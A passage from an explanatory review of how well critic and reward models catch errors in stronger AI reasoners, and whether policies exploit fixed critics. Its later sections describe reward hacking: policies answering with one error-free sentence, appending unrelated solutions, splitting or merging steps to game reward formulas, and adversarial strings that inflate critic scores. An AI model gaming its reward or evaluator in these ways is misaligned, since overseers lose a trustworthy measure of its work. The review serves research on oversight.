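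The pattern appeared in deployed models too. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that *Mind the Gap* found no factual gap because the models had seen the facts often enough to produce them as reliably as they could check them. An accuracy of 41% seems low for facts seen that often, although the average could combine well-known and unknown facts. The results may also differ because GPT-5.4 judged scores that the researchers had altered, while Song's models judged their own mistakes, which are presumably the wrong answers they find most plausible.

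Other results from Davidson and colleagues support this explanation. When asked which song held a given position in a music chart, models were worse at rejecting the song that held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Models trained on an updated fact produced the new answer but often accepted the old one as well. A critic can thus have a low miss rate on random errors and a much higher one on errors close to something true.

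Models can also be better at producing work than at judging it. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work by West and colleagues on this apparent pattern, called the "generative AI paradox". They note that the tasks in that work differ from factual recall, and leave open why the gap reverses. The smallest models in *Mind the Gap* are a simple example, since they could solve some problems but gained nothing from checking their own answers.

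### Weak provers and critics trained on easy problems

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues reward a step according to how much it helps a separate model, the prover, reach the right answer. If the prover succeeds in 20% of its attempts before the step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.3. They found that provers weaker than the policy could still improve it. A very strong prover may even be less useful, because it can recover from bad steps and so succeeds almost as often after them as after good ones. A prover that always fails is uninformative too.

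This doesn't show that a weak model can recognise errors on its own, because known final answers determine whether the prover's attempts succeed. Like the continuation labels described earlier, the reward doesn't measure whether a step is valid. A good step gets no reward if the prover can't build on it, so using a prover that is too much weaker than the policy would discourage the reasoning that makes the policy stronger.

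*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun and colleagues, trains critics on the easier levels of a competition-mathematics benchmark and uses them to rank or reward solutions at the harder levels. The critics improved results on hard problems without any human supervision at that difficulty. This is plausible if a hard solution consists mostly of familiar steps in a longer and less obvious order. But all the problems came from one benchmark, with similar mathematics at every level, and the study tested a gap in problem difficulty more than a gap in capability between the two models. The cross-model comparison in *Mind the Gap*, from later the same year, tests the capability gap more directly, although its verifiers were prompted rather than specially trained. It reports that weak verifiers don't always help, which is a reason not to treat the results of the two earlier studies as a general rule.

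### A theorem about learned step checkers

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verify to Amplify* that a learned critic can make a poor generator reliable. Their critic takes a problem and a partial solution and predicts whether the last step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. An expert supplies the true labels during training. The theorem assumes that the class of critics considered includes one that labels every step as the expert does.

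The generator only has to be *α-good* on a problem, meaning that whenever its solution so far is correct, its next step is correct with probability at least α. With α = 0.5 and 20 steps, it might complete a correct solution only once in a million attempts. If a perfect critic rejects every bad step and the generator retries it, the generator needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in all, as in the example of the binary digits.

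The learned critic isn't perfect, so the combined system gives up and answers "I don't know" if it goes too long without an acceptable step. Let γ be the share of problems on which the generator is α-good. With high probability over the training process, the theorem guarantees that

- the system outputs a wrong solution on at most a share ε_s of problems;
- it answers "I don't know" on at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ of them.

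Here ε_s comes from accepting wrong steps, ε_c comes from rejecting right ones, and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. More training problems and expert labels make ε_s and ε_c smaller.

This guarantee does not depend on the capability gap. The critic never has to solve a problem, and the generator can be much better at solving than any critic in the class. But Balcan and colleagues point out that their condition on the generator fits best when "correct" also means making progress, because every correct partial solution must have a correct next step. For such problems, the expert and the critic have to judge whether a step makes progress toward a solution, which can be hard, as the knapsack problem shows.

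The guarantee also limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, not of the problems the system answers. If ε_s is 1% and the system answers every problem, at most 1% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only 5% of problems, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong. When most problems are too hard for the generator, a low ε_s is a weaker guarantee than a low error rate among accepted answers.

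### Why the critic must train on its own mistakes

Balcan and colleagues show that a critic can fail if it is trained to imitate the expert's verdicts in recorded sessions between the generator and the expert. This training would be easier, but the generator may respond to a rejection. If the critic wrongly rejects a good step, the generator might abandon a sound approach and try something it would never have written under the expert's supervision. The critic then has to judge a kind of step that its training data doesn't contain.

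The proof constructs a generator that behaves this way. After a correct step is rejected, the generator often proposes one particular faulty step, which never appears when the expert supervises. A critic trained on m recorded sessions then either rejects a lot of good work or accepts errors at a rate of at least about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the class of critics. Training on sessions that the critic itself took part in lowers the rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants too, the rates are roughly 1% and 0.01%. The construction is deliberately extreme, but in ordinary cases too, wrongly rejecting a correct step can lead the critic to miss an error later.

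### When the policy trains against the critic

The theorem covers a generator that reacts to the critic within a problem but starts afresh on the next, with its underlying behaviour unchanged. Reinforcement learning breaks that assumption because training produces a different generator after the procedure has chosen a critic and tested it on the earlier generator.

Pure reweighting of the next steps would do limited harm. If the generator ignored past rejections, the mix of right and wrong accepted steps would stay the same. But the system would give up less often and would give wrong answers to some of the problems it used to abandon. The bound on ε_s could then fail even without any new kind of error.

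The guarantee offers no protection if the policy produces new faulty steps that the critic accepts, or if training on one problem makes an accepted fault more common on others, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The critic's error rate was measured only on steps that the old generator proposed. Training could also make correct steps so rare that the policy no longer meets the α-good condition.

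A more robust part of the theory limits how many mistakes the critic's learning rule can make while the expert keeps correcting it. The limit holds for any sequence of solutions, even one chosen to fool the critic. When the class of candidate critics is finite, the rule follows the majority of those that have agreed with the expert so far, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a million candidates, it can make at most 19 mistakes. A policy in training could trigger those mistakes sooner but couldn't cause more of them. However, a critic that must never accept a wrong step can make far more mistakes. For some classes of a million candidates, it might reject correct work 999,999 times before it had learned enough.

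So the theory gives much more support to a critic that keeps learning from the policy's new outputs than to one that stays fixed. But neural networks don't keep an explicit list of candidates, and Balcan and colleagues say their algorithms may be too slow in practice. They also leave open what happens when the expert's labels contain errors or when no critic in the class is fully correct. A large capability gap makes both more likely. If the policy's steps depend on ideas that no critic of a given size can follow, the class contains no perfect critic, and if people can't follow them either, the labels will be wrong too. A complete list of correct solutions could replace the expert for problems that have only a few, but someone would have to find them all first.

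## Are a stronger reasoner's errors harder to catch?

A stronger reasoner's errors are mostly harder to catch, at least for critics that check whole solutions without special instructions. The miss rates of 32% and 83% in the earlier calculations come from Zhou and colleagues. Their critic, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They used off-the-shelf models and trained none of them against a critic, so the difference reflects the errors these policies ordinarily make, or how the researchers measured them.

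### One critic, fifteen policies

The study used 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model solved the problems and then checked solutions from all 15. The set included 2,347 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiads, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions on logic, reading and graduate science. For each problem, the critics checked eight of each model's 64 attempts, four of them wrong where possible, and gave one verdict on each whole solution.

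In all three subjects, nearly every critic caught a smaller share of the errors as the policy got stronger. Critics also accepted a slightly larger share of the correct solutions.

The 17% comes from a pair with a real capability gap. On one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. But the decline seems to run across the whole range of policies rather than starting when the policy overtakes the critic, so even a critic that solves the problems better than the policy misses more errors as the policy improves.

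Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, which might be the only reason their errors are hard to catch. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every model got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong solution per model for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Even with every model compared on the same problems, the catch rate still declined as the models got stronger. Problem difficulty alone also had no consistent effect on the catch rate of ordinary critics.

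This control doesn't remove problems whose reference answers are wrong. Every correct solution to such a problem counts as an error, so the problem always passes the filter. A strong policy will often solve it correctly, and accepting that solution then counts as a miss for the critic. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers that failed the automatic comparison, but that doesn't help when the reference itself is wrong. Still, bad labels probably can't explain the whole drop. Suppose the critic really caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's errors and wrongly rejected 5% of its correct solutions. About four in five of the supposed errors would have to be correct solutions for the measured catch rate to fall to 17%.

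A more basic limit is that the study labels each solution by its final answer, not its steps, so a critic is marked wrong for rejecting a right answer reached through a faulty step. The multiple-choice format makes such answers more likely. The study therefore measures how often critics miss wrong answers, which is only indirect evidence of how often they miss wrong steps.

Despite the lower catch rate, the stronger policy's accepted solutions were usually still less likely to be wrong than the weaker policy's, as in the earlier calculation. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points below Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. Across the full set of problems, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger policy.

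### What makes the errors harder to see

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the kind of error. Weak policies contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic or facts wrong, or stop without giving a final answer. Strong policies more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, as GPT-4o did in the primes example. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for the three kinds of surface error, and it found them less often in stronger policies' solutions.

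But GPT-4.1-mini is itself a critic. If it also overlooks faults in well-organised work, its counts would fall even if the errors did not change. The decline is probably partly real, because a contradiction or a missing answer is easier to spot than a missing case.

Some of the critic's 68% catch rate with weak policies may come from rejecting solutions that have no final answer, which a simple format check would also find. Its catch rate on weak policies' mathematical errors could be lower, and the drop to 17% could be less steep than it looks.

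The critic and policy in that pair also come from the same model family, so they may reason in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu and colleagues, who found that checking works particularly well when the two models come from different families. But the decline can't be mainly due to a shared family, because it appeared for nearly every critic. It was milder, but still present, for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

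### Stronger critics help least on hard problems

One remedy is to use a critic that is better at solving the problems. This works well for problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of correct solutions accepted) rose almost linearly with the critic's own pass rate.

On hard problems, which the 15 models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts on average, greater problem-solving ability did less to improve a critic's balanced accuracy, which levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly moved in the other two subjects. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B did about equally well as critics despite a 20-point difference in how many they could solve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable checking requires a level of problem-solving ability that none of their models reached there.

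Balanced accuracy also falls when a critic rejects correct work, so missed errors alone don't explain the flat line. Critics reject correct work partly because they often re-solve the problem, as in the coloured-balls example. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a mistake it made in solving the problem itself.

Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model a good critic, either. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates near 100%, but their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about 10 points. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the critic also helped little when the policy was strong, because both critics missed most of the policy's errors.

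### Expert labels on olympiad solutions

*Hard2Verify* supplies the step labels that Zhou and colleagues lack. The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. They marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or had too little justification.

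For each of 29 critics, the benchmark reports the arithmetic and harmonic means of the catch rate on wrong steps and the acceptance rate on right ones. Both rates can be calculated from these means by assuming that the higher rate is the one for right steps, which is the pattern described in the benchmark's analysis. The last column applies the accepted-error formula to those rates. Without a critic, the value in that column would be 42%.

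| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | Accepted steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 88% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 95% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 98% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 92% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% | 97% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 98% | 40% |

The weakest critics accept almost everything, so filtering with them is hardly better than not filtering. They do much better on older benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 2.5 here. The 72-billion-parameter PRM of Zhang and colleagues fell from 78.3 to 37.3. These drops reflect several changes, including harder problems, stronger policies, open-ended answers and stricter marking, so the effect of the policy can't be isolated.

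GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as critics of their own and one another's solutions. All three found the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, easiest to catch. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct, so the catch rate follows ability only roughly. The marking scheme may also distort the comparison, because one early mistake can make ten later steps wrong, and a critic that notices the mistake may get credit for catching all of them.

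The disagreements between critics and experts often concern missing justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model by ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another solution, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof by cases that left out a case, the same kind of omission as in the primes example.

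*Hard2Verify* also reports that when the three models checked their own solutions, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The benchmark's creators take this as a sign that a critic may not need to be as powerful as the policy. But this is a low bar, because a critic that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps that are correct, so its checking score equals the policy's solving score. A critic exceeds that score if it catches more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it rejects. Claude Sonnet 4 can do this while missing more than half of the wrong steps.

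### When the critic has never seen such text

PRMs can also fail on strong reasoners for a reason unrelated to how subtle the errors are. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used PRMs to guide seven language models through mathematics problems. The PRMs improved models that write conventional solutions, but they did not improve reasoning models, which write long trains of thought before answering, and sometimes made them worse.

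To find out why, the researchers examined Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. Of the reasoning-related features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematical content. Reasoning models also comment on their own thinking in ways not found in standard solutions, and Dontsov and colleagues conclude that this makes the PRM's scores unreliable.

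If they are right, a weak model writing in the same style would cause similar trouble, and the capability gap would not be the cause. Style and ability have improved together in recent models, so it is easy to mistake one effect for the other. As with the absolute gap discussed earlier, a PRM can also fail to raise accuracy without having a high miss rate.

### Smaller critics with better instructions

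The evidence so far suggests that weaker models are poor critics of strong reasoning. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the problem comes from how people prompt these models. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models at checking olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by people. A proof usually counted as correct only if it had earned full marks.

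Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest gap for models so different in scale. However, the smaller models were up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict in all three identical runs.

Balanced accuracy also understates the difference that matters most here. On average, the smaller models' miss rate was 13.3 points higher, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. Averaging the two rates roughly halves the first difference. (The terminology can confuse readers who compare the studies. Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a "false negative", whereas Zhou and colleagues use that term for a rejected correct solution.)

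The critic missed errors in two ways. Sometimes it repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved the proof. At other times it filled in a missing argument itself, then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. Both mistakes can happen even when the critic can do the relevant mathematics, and the second suggests that it could do at least some of it.

Naik and colleagues then looked for instructions that would avoid these failures. They gave GPT-5 Mini 140 flawed proofs, along with a correct proof and the grading scheme for each, and had it describe the errors. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, repeatedly rewrote a set of prompts for the critic, GPT-OSS-120B. For each proof, at least one prompt was meant to lead the critic to the described error, not just to a rejection. Across twelve prompts, the critic found all but 3 of the 140 errors, or all but 5 according to the paper's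 list of contributions.

One prompt tells the critic to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and another tells it to look for counterexamples to every stated lemma. A third tells the critic to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs, which makes use of the critic's tendency to fill gaps. With the strictest prompt alone, the critic found only 108 of the errors, so the result depends on using several different checks.

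This is good evidence that the critic could recognise most of these errors, but a few things weaken it:

- The search used known errors, and the 137 successes are on the same proofs that shaped the prompts. Claude Code had instructions to keep the prompts general, but one of them warns about lemmas on splitting trees by removing an edge and even offers a star-shaped graph as a counterexample. That looks like a hint taken from a particular proof.
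- GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them by hand.
- The prompts also reject correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them for a single prompt. A critic that rejected a proof whenever any of the twelve objected would reject at least that many.
- The same prompts found only 90 of the 140 errors with Qwen3.5-35B, though they found 137 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. In both cases, about 15% of the faults these critics reported did not match the described error.

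For practical use, the researchers ran a second search that also rewarded accepting correct proofs. The resulting procedure calls the critic twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On the largest benchmark, the smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, then missed 14% of flawed proofs, almost three times GPT-5.2's 5%, and rejected 14% of correct ones. That benchmark includes the proofs used in the search, which probably makes the smaller model's results look slightly better than they would on new proofs.

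The variety of the checks seems to matter more than their number. Running the best single prompt twelve times did worse than using the varied set. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt also did worse, working about as well as an ordinary prompt.

### Proving and checking in newer models

In more recent models, too, the ability to solve problems is only loosely related to the ability to check solutions. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had labelled. They did not compare how critics performed on weaker and stronger policies, so their study does not repeat the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They also selected proofs on which repeated checks by a 35-billion-parameter model disagreed, so the errors are probably harder to catch than usual.

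GPT-5.5, the best at writing proofs, caught 73% of invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best at writing undergraduate proofs but caught only 38%, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, a far weaker prover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote somewhat weaker undergraduate proofs than Claude Opus 4.8 but caught 71%. Critics also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues also graded the critic's explanation, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs dropped to 55%.

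On the 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, models that were better at proving generally scored higher on invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, so proving ability correlated only weakly with the combined score (0.21). These figures are rough because they cover only eleven models, but they suggest that some of the apparent improvement in error detection is greater strictness. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and found that it had nearly always treated a harmless omission or a choice of notation as a serious fault.

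Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check proofs, using roughly 2,000 expert-labelled examples and 1,200 repaired proofs. They compared it with GPT-5.5 on 94 proofs held out from training:

| Critic | Invalid proofs caught | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 35B model before training | 52% | 76% |
| 35B model after training, one pass | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 63% |

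The small critic had the better combined score because it accepted more valid proofs, but GPT-5.5 caught slightly more errors. The small critic caught more than GPT-5.5 only when it had to approve a proof eight times before accepting it. The comparison also favours the small critic, which had been trained on other proofs of the benchmark's problems and could consult a reference solution. Still, training on about 3,200 examples raised its catch rate by 25 points, which is a large gain. So few examples probably taught it little new mathematics, which suggests that they mainly taught it what to look for and how strict to be.

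### Missing ability or a poorly directed check

A critic can have a blind spot because it can't recognise an error, or because it could but doesn't make the right check. The primes example is the second kind, because the critic was able to solve that problem.

One way to tell the two apart is to give the same critic a different instruction that doesn't reveal the error. If the critic then finds the error and explains it correctly, it already had the ability. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because another instruction might have worked.

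By this test, poor direction explains many of the missed errors. GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of the 140 errors with one prompt or another, although hints in those prompts inflate the count. Longer reasoning also helps. In *Hard2Verify*, the same model's step-level score rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to label every step, instead of only locating the first error, raised its score for finding that error from 52 to 63. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45 to 34, so more detailed instructions don't always help.

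The evidence that critics lack the ability to catch these errors is more indirect. It comes from the hard problems where stronger critics did no better, the 50 errors that Qwen3.5-35B missed with every one of the twelve prompts, and critics such as Llama-3.3-70B that catch almost no errors in olympiad proofs. Better prompts might improve all of these results somewhat, but they are unlikely to raise a 10% catch rate to 80%.

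A critic may miss an error because its check is poorly directed or because it lacks the ability to find the error. Better instructions, more computation or a little training can correct a poorly directed check, even if the critic remains worse than the policy at solving problems. If the critic lacks the ability, the remedy is a more capable critic or a policy that writes its steps in a form the critic can follow.

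It isn't clear which kind is responsible for the fall from 68% to 17%. Zhou and colleagues also tried prompting the critic to solve the problem first or to check step by step, and the decline persisted under both prompts. But these were general instructions, unlike the targeted set that Naik and colleagues assembled. Naik and colleagues compared critics and did not vary the strength of the policy. A direct test would give Qwen2.5-72B a varied set of checks and measure whether its catch rate still fell as steeply from Llama-3.1-8B's errors to Qwen3-32B's, with its rate of rejecting correct work held constant.

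The two kinds of blind spot also become harder to tell apart as proofs get longer, because knowing where to look takes skill. A dozen instructions can cover the familiar errors in olympiad proofs, but a policy that uses a less familiar argument can make a mistake that none of them mentions, and somebody then has to work out a new one. Naik and colleagues had correct proofs and grading schemes to guide their search, which a developer would not have if their policy had solved a problem that nobody else can solve.

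## Do more capable policies exploit a fixed critic more?

Several experiments train language models of different sizes against one fixed critic. The results are mixed, and most don't show larger policies exploiting the critic more. A policy exploits its critic when training raises the critic's score without a matching rise in true quality. Over-optimization occurs when training continues past the point where quality starts to fall while the score still rises. The catch rates in the previous section came from policies that had never trained against the critic, so they can't show whether stronger policies are also better at finding work that the critic overrates.

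### Larger policies under the same critic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early reason to expect stronger policies to exploit rewards more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents of different abilities on hand-written rewards that only approximated the real goal. More capable agents often earned a higher reward while doing worse at the real goal, and sometimes their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability. In a traffic simulation that rewarded the cars' average speed, for instance, a larger network learned to keep cars from merging so that traffic on the main road stayed fast. However, these agents were not language models, and their rewards were formulas rather than learned critics.

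Gao and colleagues briefly compared two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one did not exploit a fixed reward model more. They trained both against the same 12-million-parameter reward model and treated a much larger reward model's score as the true score. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from training. But the true score peaked at almost the same KL distance from the starting policy in both cases, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the true score was also almost the same. They call this counterintuitive, since one might expect a larger policy to over-optimize much faster.

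Both policies were at least a hundred times the size of that critic, so perhaps both were already strong enough to find the outputs it overrated. But a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, larger than one policy and smaller than the other, gave similar results. A weakness of both comparisons is that the model used as ground truth had 6 billion parameters, no more than the larger policy. If that policy found outputs that both the critic and this model overrated, the experiment would count them as real improvement.

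A later study did find a difference, but only under one kind of critic. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge picks the better one, and training makes the preferred story more likely. One version of the judge reasons before it picks, and the other answers immediately. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes rates the stories' "true" quality by comparing them in pairs.

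Under the reasoning judge, the true rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of roughly 460 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end. The 8-billion policy still had the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped training in time would have preferred it. Under the answer-only judge, larger policies got higher ratings, and the 8-billion policy peaked at step 450.

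The early peak doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured training by how far the policy had moved, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps. A larger policy that learns faster would cover the same distance in fewer steps, so it would peak sooner even if it were no more prone to exploit the critic at a given distance. The surviving records of KL distance are too incomplete to check this, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause. The earlier decline is a problem either way for a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps.

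It is also unclear why the answer-only judge held up better, since it was the less accurate of the two on a fixed test set. The reference model is an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may favor the same features that the policy learned to produce. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint under the answer-only judge opened with the same line, and the reference still rated them highly. When a different, 235-billion-parameter judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the answer-only ones in only 42 of 80 cases. Stories also have no valid or invalid steps, so the study applies to process supervision only by analogy.

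### Three policy sizes and a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a critic somewhat closer to a step-level one. Each medical or scientific question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The critic marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. The researchers checked the critic against a panel of three frontier models and counted a "met" mark as wrong only if all three rejected it.

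They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. Every 25 training iterations, they measured the share of the critic's newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly. This is a kind of accepted-error rate, restricted to the policy's latest gains. It started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies.

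The panel gave larger policies higher scores, while the critic's scores ended at similar levels across sizes. The total gap between the critic and the panel was therefore smaller for larger policies, even though their new credits were as dubious as the smaller policies'. Part of the climb may also come from how it is measured. Once a policy of any size stops improving, the criteria that change from "not met" to "met" between two checkpoints are probably borderline, and the panel would reject those more often.

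### Two policy sizes and a step-level critic

Only one of these comparisons uses a PRM, and its result is in the opposite direction. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the critic. In one arm, the reward was the product of the PRM's step scores, and in another it was whether the final answer was right. The table gives the average accuracy over their six mathematics benchmarks.

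| Policy | Trained on final answers | Trained on PRM scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.8% | 10.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.0% | 40.9% |

Training on the PRM's scores severely damaged the weaker policy but did almost no damage to the stronger one. The accepted-error formula suggests that this is because a policy that is mostly wrong gives the critic mostly errors, some of which it will accept, and less correct work to reward than a policy that often gets problems right.

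This comparison needs some caution because Agrawal and colleagues don't make it. They were testing their own training method, and the two policies may have had different training settings. Neither policy had overtaken the critic, which derives from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a specialised mathematics model. *ScalePRM* lists that model's score on a standard set of competition problems as 83.6%, against 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The result shows what can happen as a policy approaches its critic's ability, but not what happens after the policy surpasses it.

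### Exploitation without a capability gap

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy in that table exploited a critic derived from a model that was much better at mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training a policy of the same size on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with only a PRM's score as the reward. They tried this with two PRMs, each at least as large as the policy.

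Under Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3% to 4%. Under Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered all of them with one sentence, which announced that it would now solve the problem step by step. (The paper's abstract merges the two runs into a single headline about rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%.)

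That sentence contains no wrong step. The Qwen critic looks for the first error, and the reward was the minimum of its step scores, so a solution consisting of one error-free sentence gets the full reward. The critic judged the step correctly, but the reward did not require the solution to include an answer.

The Skywork run is less clear-cut. To measure how much of the reward gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). Accuracy barely changed, so the other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning. It could come from more elaborate working or from mathematical errors that the critic can't detect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

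The problems were also far too hard for this policy. It produced so few correct solutions to reinforce that even a fairly good critic would mostly have been choosing among wrong ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the same critics would perform with a policy that solves half of its problems.

Attacking a critic directly doesn't reliably predict how it will hold up in training. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions. One such string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on solutions not used in the search. Against the Qwen PRM, the search ended with a lower score than it started with, yet ordinary training broke that critic within 100 steps. The researchers interpret the search result as resistance, but an attack that lowers the score it is meant to raise may just be a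 failed search.

### Exploiting the way a reward counts steps

Some exploits depend on how the developer turns step verdicts into a reward. *ScalePRM* describes three that arose in training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a 14-billion-parameter critic.

In the simplest exploit, the policy solved an unrelated problem and appended it to its answer. The critic graded the appended problem and gave it full marks. Test accuracy fell almost to zero while the reward was at its maximum.

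The second exploit appeared when 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the critic marked as correct and 60% was its overall verdict. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. A rejected solution with one wrong step out of four gets a reward of 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy spreads the same work over twenty steps and only one is wrong, it gets 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, even though the mathematics is no better.

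A different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps and had the reverse effect. The policy started to write whole solutions as one step, because a single correct step earned 1 while each step in a correct ten-step solution earned 0.1. The critic then has only one large block to judge, which defeats the purpose of process supervision.

None of this takes much mathematical ability, and simple measures prevented most of it. The researchers required a single answer in a fixed format with nothing after it, and used the critic's overall verdict as the reward. Average accuracy on six benchmarks then rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on known answers. So a fixed critic can improve a policy substantially once the crude exploits are blocked. However, these scores measure only final answers, and the researchers don't report whether the reasoning behind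 them became more or less valid.

### What a better critic prevents

How much a policy exploits its critic seems to depend more on the critic's quality than on the policy's size. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against GPT-4o-mini and against the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

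| Critic | Subject | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, showed the same contrast. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, it kept nearly all of its gain. The panel consists of models, so it could share the critics' blind spots, but it agreed with human experts about as well as doctors and other specialists agree with one another. Each configuration had only one training run.

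Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 cases in which the critic had wrongly given credit. In about a third, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, the critic had treated something unstated as if the answer contained it, and in the rest it had accepted something related but too vague or different. These proportions hardly changed during training or between the two critics, although the weaker critic made about seven times as many mistakes. This looks more like amplifying errors that the critic already tended to accept than discovering new ones, though categories this broad could hide new errors.

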